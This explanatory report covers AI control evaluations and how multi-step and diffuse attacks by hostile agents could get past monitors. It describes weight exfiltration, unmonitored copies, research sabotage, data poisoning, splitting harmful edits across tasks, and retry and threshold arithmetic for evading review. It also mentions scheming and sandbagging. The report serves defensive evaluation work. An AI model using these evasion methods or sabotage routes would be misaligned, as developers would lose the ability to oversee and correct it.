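# Multi-step and diffuse attacks by AI agents in control evaluations

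## What a control evaluation tests, and what changes when the model is an agent

A control evaluation tests whether a developer's safeguards would prevent serious harm if an AI model were trying to cause it. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, introduced the term for experiments in which people play a hostile model and try to get something harmful past the safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) treats these tests as the evidence for the argument that an AI system will do no serious harm even if its goals differ from the ones its developers intended.

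Interest in these tests has grown as developers have handed more work to AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) reports that AI companies use their most capable models internally first, for work that now includes building new models and evaluating the safety of existing ones. Models in these jobs take long series of small steps, nearly all of them routine. A harmful plan could also consist of small steps, each of which would look much like the routine ones.

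### Three questions about a dangerous model

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would stop it from causing serious harm. Capability evaluations test whether the model could cause such harm, and propensity evaluations test whether it would be inclined to. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, sorts tests into these three categories.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) turned the three questions into arguments that a developer might put to a regulator. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause one in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer admits that the model could cause one but claims that it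 reliably behaves as intended. In a control argument, the developer claims that the checks around the model would prevent a catastrophe, and makes no claim that the model behaves well. For example, the developer might concede that the model could develop a weapon of mass destruction with free use of the internet, but argue that the checks would prevent this. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control as models grow more capable, and later on trustworthiness.

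The evaluation organisation METR uses a similar division in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which sorts evidence about AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI under means, motive and opportunity. METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures. The second conclusion depends on the agents' limited abilities, which METR expected to improve substantially within months.

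Probability makes the division more exact. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) frames the control question as a conditional probability: how likely is an unacceptable outcome, given that the AI will scheme? Scheming here means pursuing goals that the developers did not intend while hiding the fact from them. The risk from scheming then has two factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(scheming) × P(harm, given scheming)

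A control evaluation provides evidence about the second factor. Suppose a developer may run a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the figure Clymer and colleagues use as an illustration. If the developer could prove that the chance of scheming is at most 10%, it would need safeguards that fail against a scheming model no more than 1% of the time. If it can prove nothing about scheming, it has to set the first factor to one, and the safeguards can fail no more than 0.1% of the time. The second factor can also be low because the model is too weak to do the harm, so an evaluator who wants to attribute a low value to the safeguards has to know how often the same attacks would succeed without them.

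### Why evaluators assume a hostile model

In this setting, a model is trying to cause harm if it selects its outputs to bring that harm about. Evaluators do not need to decide whether it has intentions in the human sense. Most do not think the model they are testing is hostile, but they assume it is trying to cause harm because its tendencies are so hard to determine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both sufficient capability and a harmful propensity as conditions for humans to lose control of AI systems, and traces much of the disagreement about that risk to differing views on how future systems will tend to behave. Testing does not easily resolve this disagreement. Casper and colleagues note that models can now often detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Tests of ability have a related problem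 called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms and so appears less capable than it is.

Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* describes the assumed opponent as a model that consistently tries to defeat the safeguards, knows exactly what they are, plans well without showing its reasoning, and coordinates with other copies of itself. Redwood thinks the earliest catastrophic risks could plausibly come from less competent and less coherent models, and it does not claim that most of the danger lies in situations where all of these conditions hold. It defends the assumption on the grounds that each part is plausible and that safeguards which suffice against such an opponent would also suffice against a weaker one. Redwood compares this with the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure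 even when everything about it except the key is public.

The hostile assumption is also practical because it lets the evaluator build the best attack available and count how often it works. Without it, a developer could argue that the model plans poorly or does not know about a certain check, but they would have to prove it, and nobody has a dependable test for most such claims.

The assumption does not extend to unlimited skill. Some harmful output that gets past any given check almost certainly exists, and a model with unlimited skill would find it, which would make the test pointless. Redwood's first control evaluation, which concerned a model that writes code, showed that some code with a hidden flaw could pass all the safeguards. The researchers measured the proportion of attempts that passed and took it as a conservative estimate of the risk. The attacking side could take as long as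 it needed to prepare its strategy but could not see the specific test cases, so the model had to produce each attack itself.

The drawback of assuming a skilful opponent is that the test will undervalue some safeguards that work well against a hostile but clumsy model. Redwood suggests that about half of research on AI control should make the full set of assumptions. It has also become less enthusiastic about these assumptions, mainly because it doubts that AI companies will ever have to prove safety to so strict a standard.

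### The roles, and what counts as failure

The tested model is the one that the developer wants to use. It will usually not attack of its own accord during a test, so a red team of people or models plays the hostile AI. In the usual arrangement, as Redwood Research describes it, the red team builds an adversarial substitute for every model that might plausibly be scheming, while models that the developer has good reason to trust stay as they are. The defenders, often called the blue team, design the checks and review meant to prevent the model from causing harm.

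A judge then decides whether harm occurred. The judge may be a person, a program or a fixed rule, but it must not depend on the checks being tested, or every attack that got past them would be recorded as a safe run. This independence is possible in an experiment because the judge can be given the red team's goal, information that nobody has when the model is in real use.

A control evaluation is less informative when the red team is weak. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) formalizes this as a requirement that the red team's strategies set an upper bound on what the system itself could do. This bound becomes hard to defend once the system's abilities approach those of human experts. The developer must also justify the red team's affordances, meaning what its model is allowed to know, remember or do in the test.

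Evaluators need to define failure before the test starts. They can't let a real catastrophe happen in order to count it, so they choose narrower events to stand in for it. Clymer and colleagues advise developers to break the vague claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe" into concrete ones, such as that the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, will not leave the server. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* describes a wider range of threats. A model could break a security rule of the company running it, for instance by starting copies of itself that nobody monitors. It could sabotage work that safety depends on, such as research into training later models safely. It could also cause other damage, for example by persuading staff to disregard safety concerns. Breaking a security rule tends to take few harmful actions, while the other harms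 tend to take many, which is roughly the difference between a concentrated and a diffuse threat.

The safeguards fail when the harm happens before anyone stops it. An attempt that a check catches in time counts in their favour, even if it would be alarming outside a test. Safeguards that blocked everything the model produced would never fail in this sense, so an evaluator also has to record how much useful work gets through.

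### From one answer to a week of work

In its simplest use, a language model takes a question and returns one answer. The answer may be wrong or dangerous, but it has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it, and the whole answer can be checked before then.

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by acting, seeing what happened and acting again. Casper and colleagues identify the ability to act directly on connected systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation group Apollo Research, distinguish a model's capabilities and propensities from external factors, which include its setting, the resources it can reach and its permissions. A developer can turn a chat model into an agent by changing only these external factors, and that change can make new harms possible.

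Many agents work in a shell environment, a text interface for running commands on a computer. The model receives a description of the task and writes a command. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to a running record, which the model reads before writing its next command. The cycle repeats until the agent reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or cost.

For example, an agent might maintain a small calendar program for a week. Users and staff file tickets that report faults or request changes. Monday's ticket is about appointments appearing an hour late after the clocks change. The agent lists the project's files, opens the one that handles dates, edits two lines and runs the tests. One test fails, so it edits the file again. When the tests pass, it adds a sentence to a notes file about how the program stores times.

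Each thing the agent does here, such as running a command or editing a file, is an action. The ticket is the task, a piece of work with a start and an end. The full sequence of actions on the ticket, from listing the files to writing the note, is a trajectory. The corrected lines and the note are persistent state, which is anything one action leaves behind that a later action or task can use. On Wednesday another ticket asks for email reminders. The model has not changed, and the agent begins with an empty record and no memory of Monday, but it gets the times right at the first attempt because it finds the note in the project's files.

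An agent that closes five tickets a day, at forty actions each, produces 25 trajectories and 1,000 actions in a working week.

### Two ways to split an attack

Suppose that on Tuesday the support staff ask for more detail in the program's error reports, and the agent adds the user's upcoming appointments. On Thursday a ticket asks that outside volunteers be able to help with faults, and the agent makes the error reports public. Each edit does what its ticket asked, and a sensible programmer might have made either one, but together they make people's appointments public. A careless team could do this by accident. If a hostile agent did it on purpose, it would be a multi-step attack, meaning one whose harm requires several actions.

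The attack in this example is split across two tasks, with one half in Tuesday's trajectory and the other in Thursday's. An attack can also be split across the actions of a single task. If one ticket had asked the agent to make error reports more useful to everybody, the agent could have made both edits in the same trajectory, with thirty routine actions between them.

A check that reads each action alone can miss the attack in either form, because the harm comes from the combination of actions. It must give the same verdict on an edit whatever came before it. An edit that makes error reports public is harmful if the reports contain appointments rather than only technical details, and the text of the edit may not show what they contain. The defenders could have the check flag every edit of that type, but most such edits are innocent, so the reviewers would spend their time on false alarms.

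A check that reads a whole trajectory has a better chance of catching the attack when both edits belong to one task. It has no advantage against an attack spread across tasks unless it also looks at what earlier tasks left behind, because Thursday's record does not include Tuesday's actions. Clymer and colleagues include a similar precaution in the safety case for large systems. A developer who has argued that each part is safe by itself must argue separately that the parts cannot interact to cause a catastrophe.

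An evaluator may give the agent each task in a fresh copy of the environment and delete the copy afterwards, which is convenient and makes runs easy to compare. But an attack spread across tasks cannot occur in such a test, because the files from one task no longer exist when the next begins. The evaluator would see no safeguard failures of this kind, but the developer still wouldn't know how the safeguards would perform in a company where files persist between tasks.

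## Concentrated and diffuse threats: definitions and borderline cases

The attack on the calendar program took two harmful edits, but other harms would take hundreds. An agent that wanted to hold back a research team, for example, would have to spoil many experiments, and each act of sabotage could pass for an honest mistake. The number of harmful actions a catastrophe requires affects how defenders can prevent it and how evaluators can test their defenses.

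Researchers have drawn this distinction in two main ways. In 2021, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center described settings in which any small number of decisions matters little. Researchers at Redwood Research later sorted threats by how many actions they require.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In a low-stakes setting, any small number of an AI system's decisions matters little, though the total may matter a great deal. This has the advantage, Christiano explained in an interview with Filan (2021), that the developer can keep retraining the system on the decisions it has just made. The system may behave badly for a while when its circumstances change, but no single bad decision does much damage before retraining on the new data improves its behaviour.

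His contrasting example is a system that starts killing people on one decision in every quadrillion. Its average behaviour would look excellent. The developer would almost certainly never see the bad decision in training, and retraining after it happened would be too late.

Christiano also formalized the idea. The system makes decisions numbered 1 to T. The damage that one decision can do is limited to ρ, and the latency k is the number of decisions the system makes before the developer can retrain it on what it did. The product ρk is therefore the most damage the system can do before the developer can retrain it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates the definition and calls a setting low-stakes when ρk is small relative to the total value at stake.

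The damage one decision causes depends on what the system does next. Christiano therefore compares two futures that differ only in that decision and assumes that, in both, every later decision is one an aligned system would make, meaning a system that does what its developers want. The limit ρ is the largest possible difference in value between two such futures.

With this definition, the damage adds up neatly. Let V₀ be the expected value if an aligned system makes every decision, V₁ the value if the actual system makes the first decision and an aligned system makes the rest, and so on up to V_T, where the actual system makes them all. The total shortfall is then a sum of single steps:

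V₀ − V_T = (V₀ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂) + … + (V_{T−1} − V_T)

Each bracket is at most ρ, so the system can lose at most ρT. Christiano aims to keep the shortfall within O(ρk√T), meaning at most a constant times ρk√T.

Suppose ρ is 1 and k is 100, and ignore the constant. Over a million decisions, the system could lose up to a million units, and the bound is 1 × 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units, or 10% of the total at stake. Over 100 million decisions, the bound is 1 × 100 × 10,000 = 1 million units, or 1% of the 100 million at stake.

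The percentage falls because √T grows more slowly than T, but the permitted damage rises tenfold. If 500,000 units of damage were enough for a catastrophe, the bound would rule one out in the shorter run but not in the longer one. Faster retraining lowers both figures. With k at 10 instead of 100, the bound over a million decisions is 10,000 units, or 1%.

For a small deployment, the bound may rule out nothing. The calendar agent closes 25 tickets a week. If its developer retrains it every four weeks and treats each ticket as one decision, k is 100. The bound is then at least as large as everything at stake until the agent has closed 10,000 tickets, which would take nearly eight years. Ten copies on the same schedule would close 1,000 tickets between retrainings and would need a million tickets, or about 77 years, to reach the same point. These are worst-case figures, and retraining may work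 far better in practice, but a developer could not use the formula alone as evidence that such a deployment is safe.

### What the bound depends on

The √T comes from the theory of online learning, in which an algorithm updates itself as data arrives. Its regret is its extra loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2020) reviews a standard result for an algorithm that adjusts its parameters a little after each loss. The regret is at most 3GD√T, where D limits the size of the parameters and G limits how steeply the loss can change. If a constant of three also applied in Christiano's setting, the 10% in the example would become 30%.

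The proof works only for convex losses, which roughly have a single valley, so moving downhill always leads towards the best answer. Neural networks do not have convex losses. Christiano accepts that the bound is hard to prove for them, but he expects something similar to hold, partly because any difficulty in training would also hold back the aligned model in the comparison.

He also assumes that the developer has a correct objective, so that training scores each decision by its real effect. Developers can only approximate this, because whether a decision was good may depend on facts that come to light years later. The setting is also low-stakes only if AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

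Christiano told Filan that he likes the low-stakes condition because it is a fact about the environment, namely that nobody can ruin things very fast. He worries that assuming something about the AI instead, such as that it will adopt whatever objective its developers train it on, can hide most of the difficulty. The condition suits a control evaluation for a similar reason, because an evaluator can examine a company's permissions and procedures without first determining the model's objectives.

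A low-stakes setting can still be very dangerous, because having time to correct mistakes only helps defenders who can recognise them. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, they may score harmful steps as good ones, and retraining will then produce more of them. In the interview, he described a similar default picture of failure, in which people have less and less idea of what is going on as the world gradually goes off course, and probably do not push back very hard.

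### Counting the bad actions

A developer who wants to rely on a setting being low-stakes has to show that it is. Buhl and colleagues sketch such an argument for an agent that does research inside an AI company. They define Z as the minimum number of individually bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome. If training keeps the share of bad actions below ε, an agent that takes N actions will take at most about εN bad ones, and the developer needs εN to stay below Z.

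The developer cannot tell which errors the training signal misses or what those errors might do. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every such error has the worst possible result, as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. Control evaluations use the same adversarial assumption, but here it applies only to the share of actions that training has failed to correct.

The number of copies matters as much as the error rate. Suppose that 0.1% of the calendar agent's actions are bad, that Z is 50, and that bad actions by different copies add up. If each copy takes 1,000 actions a week, one agent would reach 50 bad actions in about a year, and fifty copies would reach that total in a week. The developer may therefore judge the setting low-stakes during a trial with one agent and be wrong after the launch.

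Buhl and colleagues propose to keep the total small by design. Their agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it might do one or two weeks of human labour. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre, which limits how many coordinated actions the agent can take. Buhl and colleagues call the low-stakes claim plausible but not proven, and it depends on the agent not being extremely superhuman.

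A large Z does not guarantee low stakes in Christiano's sense. The online notes *low vs high stakes alignment* describe a catastrophe that occurs when 100 preconditions are all met, though meeting one of them does no harm by itself. The notes leave open whether this counts as low-stakes, high-stakes or something different.

Christiano's formal definition implies that a takeover requiring 100 steps is high-stakes. If an aligned system replaced the attacker after 99 preconditions had been met, it would not satisfy the last one. By his measure, the first 99 decisions therefore do no harm and the hundredth does all of it, so ρ is as large as the catastrophe. Retraining would not help, because a score based on this measure would show nothing wrong with the first 99 steps. The same 100 actions could be low-stakes if each did one hundredth of the harm. The stakes depend on how the harm is distributed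 over the actions, as well as on how many actions there are.

### Concentrated and non-concentrated failures

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research classifies failures rather than settings. A failure is concentrated if something very bad happens in a small number of actions or a short time, and non-concentrated if the AI has to behave badly in many actions. "Badly" means differently from how the AI would have behaved if it were not actively misaligned, so mistakes that an honest model would also make do not count. The word "diffuse" comes from Vivek Hebbar, whose 2025 post on diffuse threats such as research sabotage appears in Redwood Research's *Reading List*.

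Greenblatt places violations of security rules, one of Redwood's three groups of threats, mostly at the concentrated end. These rules are well-defined properties that a company needs to maintain, for example that every agent it uses internally is monitored. An agent might break them by raising its own permissions, starting a large undeclared training run, or copying its weights to an outside server. A few actions can be enough, because breaking the most important rules may leave nothing to constrain the agent. Only a model with internal or otherwise privileged access can break these rules.

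Sabotage of important work and harmful side effects are mostly non-concentrated, because a single success would usually achieve little. A model might sabotage work by making the results generally poor or by aiming for a particular outcome, such as a hidden flaw in the next generation of models. Side effects include making money for harmful projects.

Concentrated and diffuse threats overlap, and one can make the other easier to carry out. For example, an agent that does many small pieces of security work badly could leave a weakness that makes a later break-in possible. An evaluator who tests the poor work and the break-in separately could miss this connection.

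Greenblatt ranks both kinds of threat near the top of his priorities. He puts preventing unmonitored copies of the AI from running inside the company first, and getting useful work that the AI has not sabotaged second. This order assumes a developer willing to make a considerable effort, such as a six-month pause. For a less willing developer, he would put useful work first, because preventing unmonitored copies might not be feasible.

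He concludes from this distinction that when a few actions can do great harm, defenders sometimes have to hold up a suspicious action until someone has reviewed it, and the review has to be quick because it delays real work. When nothing very bad can happen quickly, the work can continue and the review can come later. Choosing which actions to review also helps defenders more when only a few are dangerous.

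Because Christiano's term describes a setting and Greenblatt's terms describe failures, one deployment can involve both kinds of threat. For example, an agent that writes code for a company's servers might be able to break a security rule in one afternoon and also spoil the company's research over a year. The setting is not low-stakes, because the agent could break the security rule, but the harm to the research is still diffuse.

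### Four properties that usually go together

In a typical concentrated threat, a few harmful actions are enough to cause a catastrophe, each action is strong evidence of bad intent, and the harm is quick and irreversible. In a typical diffuse threat, a catastrophe takes many actions that are each weak evidence of bad intent, and the harm builds up slowly enough for defenders to repair some of it.

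These properties would tend to occur together. An agent that must cause a catastrophe in three actions has to accomplish a lot with each one, and large departures from its assigned work are hard to explain innocently. Three actions also take less time than three thousand, so defenders have less time to undo anything. But none of the properties guarantees another, and each affects the defenders differently.

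The more harmful actions an attack involves, the more chances defenders have to detect it. If reviewers read a random 2% of an agent's actions, they have about a one-in-three chance of reading at least one of 20 harmful actions. With 200 harmful actions, the chance is about 98%. Reviewers may still not recognise a harmful action when they read it, depending on how much evidence it contains. An agent has hardly any innocent reason to send its own weights to an outside server, but it could have many innocent reasons to choose a poor setting for an experiment.

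The best measure of speed is the time between the harmful action and the last moment when defenders could still prevent the catastrophe. Speed can vary independently of the number of actions. A thousand copies of an agent could each take one harmful action in the same minute, and a reviewer who needed an hour would be too late for all of them.

*The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter* describes the opposite combination, a single action with slow consequences. In its scenario, an AI changes some code and thereby gains control of the computers it runs on. It takes no openly aggressive action for another month, while it becomes more powerful and the researchers carry on working. This delay helps the defenders only if they still have reliable information, which they may not, because the AI's control of the computers also lets it falsify what the researchers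 see.

Whether a harm is reversible is also separate from how fast it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) covers acute catastrophes and sets aside the gradual, permanent loss of human control (disempowerment) because it may have a different structure and need not involve a discrete catastrophe. A sudden disaster, by contrast, may leave enough people, knowledge and institutions for a recovery.

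### Four cases in which they separate

The first two rows below are the typical cases. Each of the others combines some properties typical of a concentrated threat with some typical of a diffuse one.

| Threat | Harmful actions | Evidence from each | Time to respond | Can defenders undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copies its weights to an outside server | Few | Strong | Very short | No |
| Agent spoils many experiments | Many | Weak | Months | Partly |
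| One critical output contains a flaw | One or a few | Often weak | Until someone relies on it | Usually, before then |
| Agent corrupts a batch of training data | One or a few | Varies | Weeks | Yes, before training |
| Agent writes insecure code that rarely runs | One or a few | Often weak | Unknown | Yes, before it runs |
| Long sequence has one incriminating step | Many | Weak, with one exception | Depends on the order | Depends on the order |

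A critical output is one on which a great deal depends. Suppose a company will decide whether to release a new model based on a single safety report, and the agent writing the report leaves out one group of tests. The omission is a single harmful action, but it looks like carelessness, so a defender who expects every one-action threat to be obvious could miss it.

Greenblatt names critical outputs as an exception to his classification and thinks developers should find them fairly easy to identify and review more closely. In the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, for example, the agent's final paper goes through several rounds of checking, and the developers use it only if it passes every one. Closer review works when people know in advance that an output is important. They may not realize this about a small piece of software that an agent writes for one project and that other teams later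 build into everything they do. Developers would have to review that software again when its use changed.

In a comment on the Redwood Research post, a reader gave two examples of actions that can be catastrophic even though no one has to block them on the spot. One is producing a batch of data that would make the next generation of models misaligned. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* treats such attacks as a serious threat and lists misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers. It describes the danger that a model with a secret loyalty could tamper with AI development to pass that loyalty on to later models.

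If the developer will not train on the data for several weeks, defenders have that time to find the problem and delete the batch. Fixing the problem after training is much harder, especially if the new model has begun to help build its successors. The data is a concentrated threat by number of actions, but until training begins, defenders can review it as slowly as they would review a diffuse threat. The developer chooses when training begins, so it can make sure the review finishes first.

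The reader's other example is code that is catastrophically insecure but rarely runs. It resembles the corrupted data, except that the defenders may not know their deadline. Suppose the code has a 1% chance of running on any given day. A ten-day review then has about a 10% chance of finishing too late. If an attacker can cause the code to run, the 1% figure no longer applies. Defenders could remove the uncertainty by keeping the code from running until the review is done, but they would then be blocking an action.

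In the last case, an attack takes many actions, and all but one of them look ordinary. The calendar agent might make forty small changes to how the program stores and shares appointments, each with a plausible reason, and at some point send everyone's appointments to an address outside the company. The attack needs many actions, as a diffuse threat does, but defenders who catch that one message have as much evidence as they would against a concentrated threat, without having to add up forty weak signs.

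How much an incriminating step helps defenders depends on when the agent has to take it. If it comes early, defenders can stop the attack before the damage is done. If it comes at the end, they have to block the step itself, because detecting it afterwards would be too late to prevent the damage. An evaluator also needs to know whether the step is unavoidable, because a skilful red team would avoid it if the agent could reach the same result with a few more ordinary-looking actions.

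### Whether the labels are still useful

These cases support the objection that labeling threats concentrated or diffuse may obscure more than it explains. If threats differ by degree in four respects, two with the same label could need quite different safeguards, as the stolen weights and the corrupted data do. Redwood Research accepts part of this objection. Greenblatt writes that failures lie on a spectrum and that defenders can often adapt measures for concentrated failures to diffuse ones.

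Threats at the concentrated and diffuse ends of the range need different tests, even though no sharp line divides them. A test designed for the theft of a model's weights, for example, would reveal almost nothing about sabotaged research, and vice versa. To test safeguards against weight theft, an evaluator can let the red team attempt the theft and record whether anything stops it in time. The evaluator measures the agent's performance on its assigned task separately. To test safeguards against sabotaged research, the evaluator has to compare the quality of the assigned work, over many tasks, with what an honest model would have produced. A single poor result proves little, because honest models produce poor results as well.

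This reply is convincing for threats that are clearly concentrated or clearly diffuse, but it does not cover those in between. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 harmful actions, which an agent could spread among 10,000 ordinary ones. A test that covers a single short task would end before the red team could complete the attack. A test that measures average quality over all the actions would probably miss it too, since only about 0.2% of them are harmful and honest mistakes could easily outnumber them. The safeguards could therefore pass both tests and still fail to stop the attack.

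The labels are therefore useful for choosing a first test, but running only one test for each label would leave a gap. A developer can narrow the gap by stating all four properties for each threat and varying the number of harmful actions. The red team might attempt versions of an attack that need one, five, 20 and 100 harmful actions to find the lengths at which the safeguards begin to fail.

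## How separate actions combine into one harm

The length at which safeguards begin to fail depends on how the harmful actions combine. In a chain, every step has to succeed. In a threshold, a certain number of harmful changes have to survive, no matter which ones. In an accumulation, every surviving change adds some harm.

Suppose an agent attempts 20 harmful actions, review has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, and the agent continues even after some are caught. If all 20 had to get through, the agent would succeed about one time in a million. If any ten were enough, it would succeed 59% of the time. If each action did a twentieth of the harm, the agent would do half of the total harm on average.

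### Chains

If an agent completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes 10 steps 60% of the time and 32 steps 19% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find how many steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

number of steps ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

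An agent that is 95% reliable at each step has an even chance of completing about 14 steps, and one that is 99% reliable has an even chance of completing 69. A small improvement in the agent, or a small weakness in the checks, can therefore make much longer attacks feasible. These figures assume that the success rate per step stays constant and that any single error ruins the attempt.

A step in an attack succeeds only if the agent carries it out correctly and no check stops it. If the agent carries out 98% of steps correctly, and 97% of those pass the checks, the probability p that a step succeeds is about 95%.

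If the agent can try each step twice, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The 32-step chain then succeeds 92% of the time instead of 19%.

This calculation assumes that nobody notices the failed tries. Let c be the probability that a failed try exposes the agent and ends the attack. With as many tries as it likes, the agent gets through a step with probability

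p / (p + (1 − p)c)

If c is one, retries don't help, and the chain succeeds 19% of the time. If c is one half, the chain succeeds 44% of the time. If c is zero, the agent always succeeds eventually. An evaluator who reports a success rate for a long attack must therefore also report how many retries the red team had and the consequences of a failed try.

Defenders benefit from the multiplication too. A check that stops 90% of attempts at one step cuts the whole chain's success rate by a factor of ten, wherever that step comes in the chain. Ten checks on ten different steps, each stopping only 20% of attempts, do almost as well, because an attack passes all ten about 11% of the time. The 11% figure assumes that the checks fail independently, and if all ten miss the same attacks, 80% of attacks get through.

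A check on one step is also much weaker if the agent can retry the step without penalty. If the check catches 90% of attempts, an agent with ten tries has a 65% chance of getting past it at least once. If the agent can reach the same result by another route, the check may not matter at all.

### The cyber kill chain

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) popularised in computer security the idea that a defender can stop an attack by blocking any one of its steps. Hutchins and his colleagues at the defence company Lockheed Martin took the term "kill chain" from American military doctrine, where it means the sequence from finding a target to assessing the strike. Their version for computer intrusions has seven phases. The attacker studies the target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, exploits a weakness to run it, installs a lasting foothold,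 opens a channel for remote control, and pursues the objective, usually stealing data.

Hutchins and colleagues argue that a single countermeasure is enough to defeat an intrusion, because the attacker has to complete every phase. They reject the conventional view that attackers have an inherent advantage.

They also address the problem of retries. Their example is an adversary who makes three attempts over seven months. In December, the defenders block the delivery and discover that the file exploits a weakness they had no defence against. In March, the adversary gets past the earlier defences with a new file and delivery method but reuses the exploit, and the attempt fails. By June, the defenders have countermeasures for most phases of the attack. Each attempt gives the defenders information, so repeated attempts work against the attacker as long as the defenders study the failures.

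The argument is weaker for an AI agent that a company runs on its own computers. The company has already given the agent access to its systems and a way to run commands, so an attack may need only the last few phases. If a check at each phase stops 30% of attempts, an attacker gets through seven phases 8% of the time and through two phases 49% of the time.

Defenders may also find it harder to recognise an attacker who is authorised to use the system. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) describes an intruder who entered Lockheed Martin's network in 2011 with valid credentials. The company's director of cybersecurity recalled that his team almost missed the intrusion because they thought the intruder was a new colleague. An AI agent working inside a company would normally have valid credentials too.

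### How well the chain formula fits real agents

Honest work also takes many steps, so ordinary tasks give some idea of how far to trust the formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's results on software and research tasks reasonably well. If the failure rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

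In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. At the typical rate of decline Hamilton estimated, an agent that completes half of all tasks of a certain length would complete about 20% of tasks four times as long, compared with 6% if the failure rate were constant.

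Two studies of long attempts found signs of the opposite. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long trajectories to 44% in the last third. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a model that completed 75.8% of short tasks would have been expected to complete 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22%. However, the average across the study's ten models levelled off, at 50.5% for long tasks and 52.1% for very long ones.

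Both patterns can occur together. Ord pointed out in his first paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the failure rate appear to decline, because the attempts that last longest are mostly at the easy tasks. The same effect could make long attacks succeed more often than the formula predicts. For example, if an agent passes each step 99% of the time in half of a company's projects and 91% in the other half, its average is 95%. That average predicts that a 32-step attack would succeed 19% of the time, but the actual success rate on a randomly chosen project is 39%.

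*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, describes the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. An evaluator who measures the success rate of each step of an attack separately and multiplies the rates could therefore overestimate or underestimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Running at least some attacks from beginning to end would show how large the error is.

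### Thresholds

Nuclear safeguards provide a real-world example of a threshold. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. In a large plant, even a tiny percentage of a year's material could add up to a significant quantity, so a state might try to divert that much in amounts too small to stand out.

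*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes the provisional guidelines that an advisory group proposed in 1977 for this quantity, the speed of detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. A developer facing a threshold attack needs four corresponding numbers, and the hardest to estimate is probably the number of harmful changes that would cause a catastrophe.

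Suppose ten harmful changes have to survive review, and review catches half of the agent's attempts. The agent then needs 20 attempts on average, and review catches about ten of them. In general, if m changes have to survive and review catches a share q, the agent needs m / (1 − q) attempts on average. At a catch rate of 90%, it would need 100 attempts, and review would catch about 90. An agent that makes exactly 20 attempts against the 50% review gets at least ten changes through 59% of the time, and it needs 26 attempts to have a better than 90% chance.

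At a 50% catch rate, the agent's chance of success depends mostly on what the ten catches lead to. If each one is plain proof of intent, the developer shuts the agent down at the first. The agent then has to get ten changes through in a row, which happens about once in a thousand attempts, so the threshold has in effect become a chain. If each one looks like an honest mistake, the reviewer rejects the change and the agent moves on to its next task.

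| Number of catches that ends the attack | Chance that ten changes survive first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 97% |

Knowing that review catches half of all harmful changes is therefore not enough to determine the result. The evaluator also needs a rule for when the developer would stop the agent, and that rule should match what the developer actually does when it finds such mistakes. If the developer routinely tolerates dozens of them, a test that ends at the third catch will make its safeguards look much better than they are.

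A developer can also respond without stopping the agent. Suppose that after the fifth catch, reviewers recheck the surviving changes, find half of them, and catch 75% of new ones from then on. The agent would have had about five surviving changes and would lose two or three. It would need about 30 more attempts to reach ten, which would make the whole attack twice as long, and reviewers would catch more than 20 of those attempts.

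An average catch rate can hide a kind of change that reviewers never notice. If reviewers catch half of all changes, they may have an even chance of catching each one, or they may always catch one kind and never catch another. In the second case, an agent that knew which kind they miss could get ten out of ten changes through. Evaluators can check for this by reporting the catch rate separately for each kind of change.

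### Accumulations

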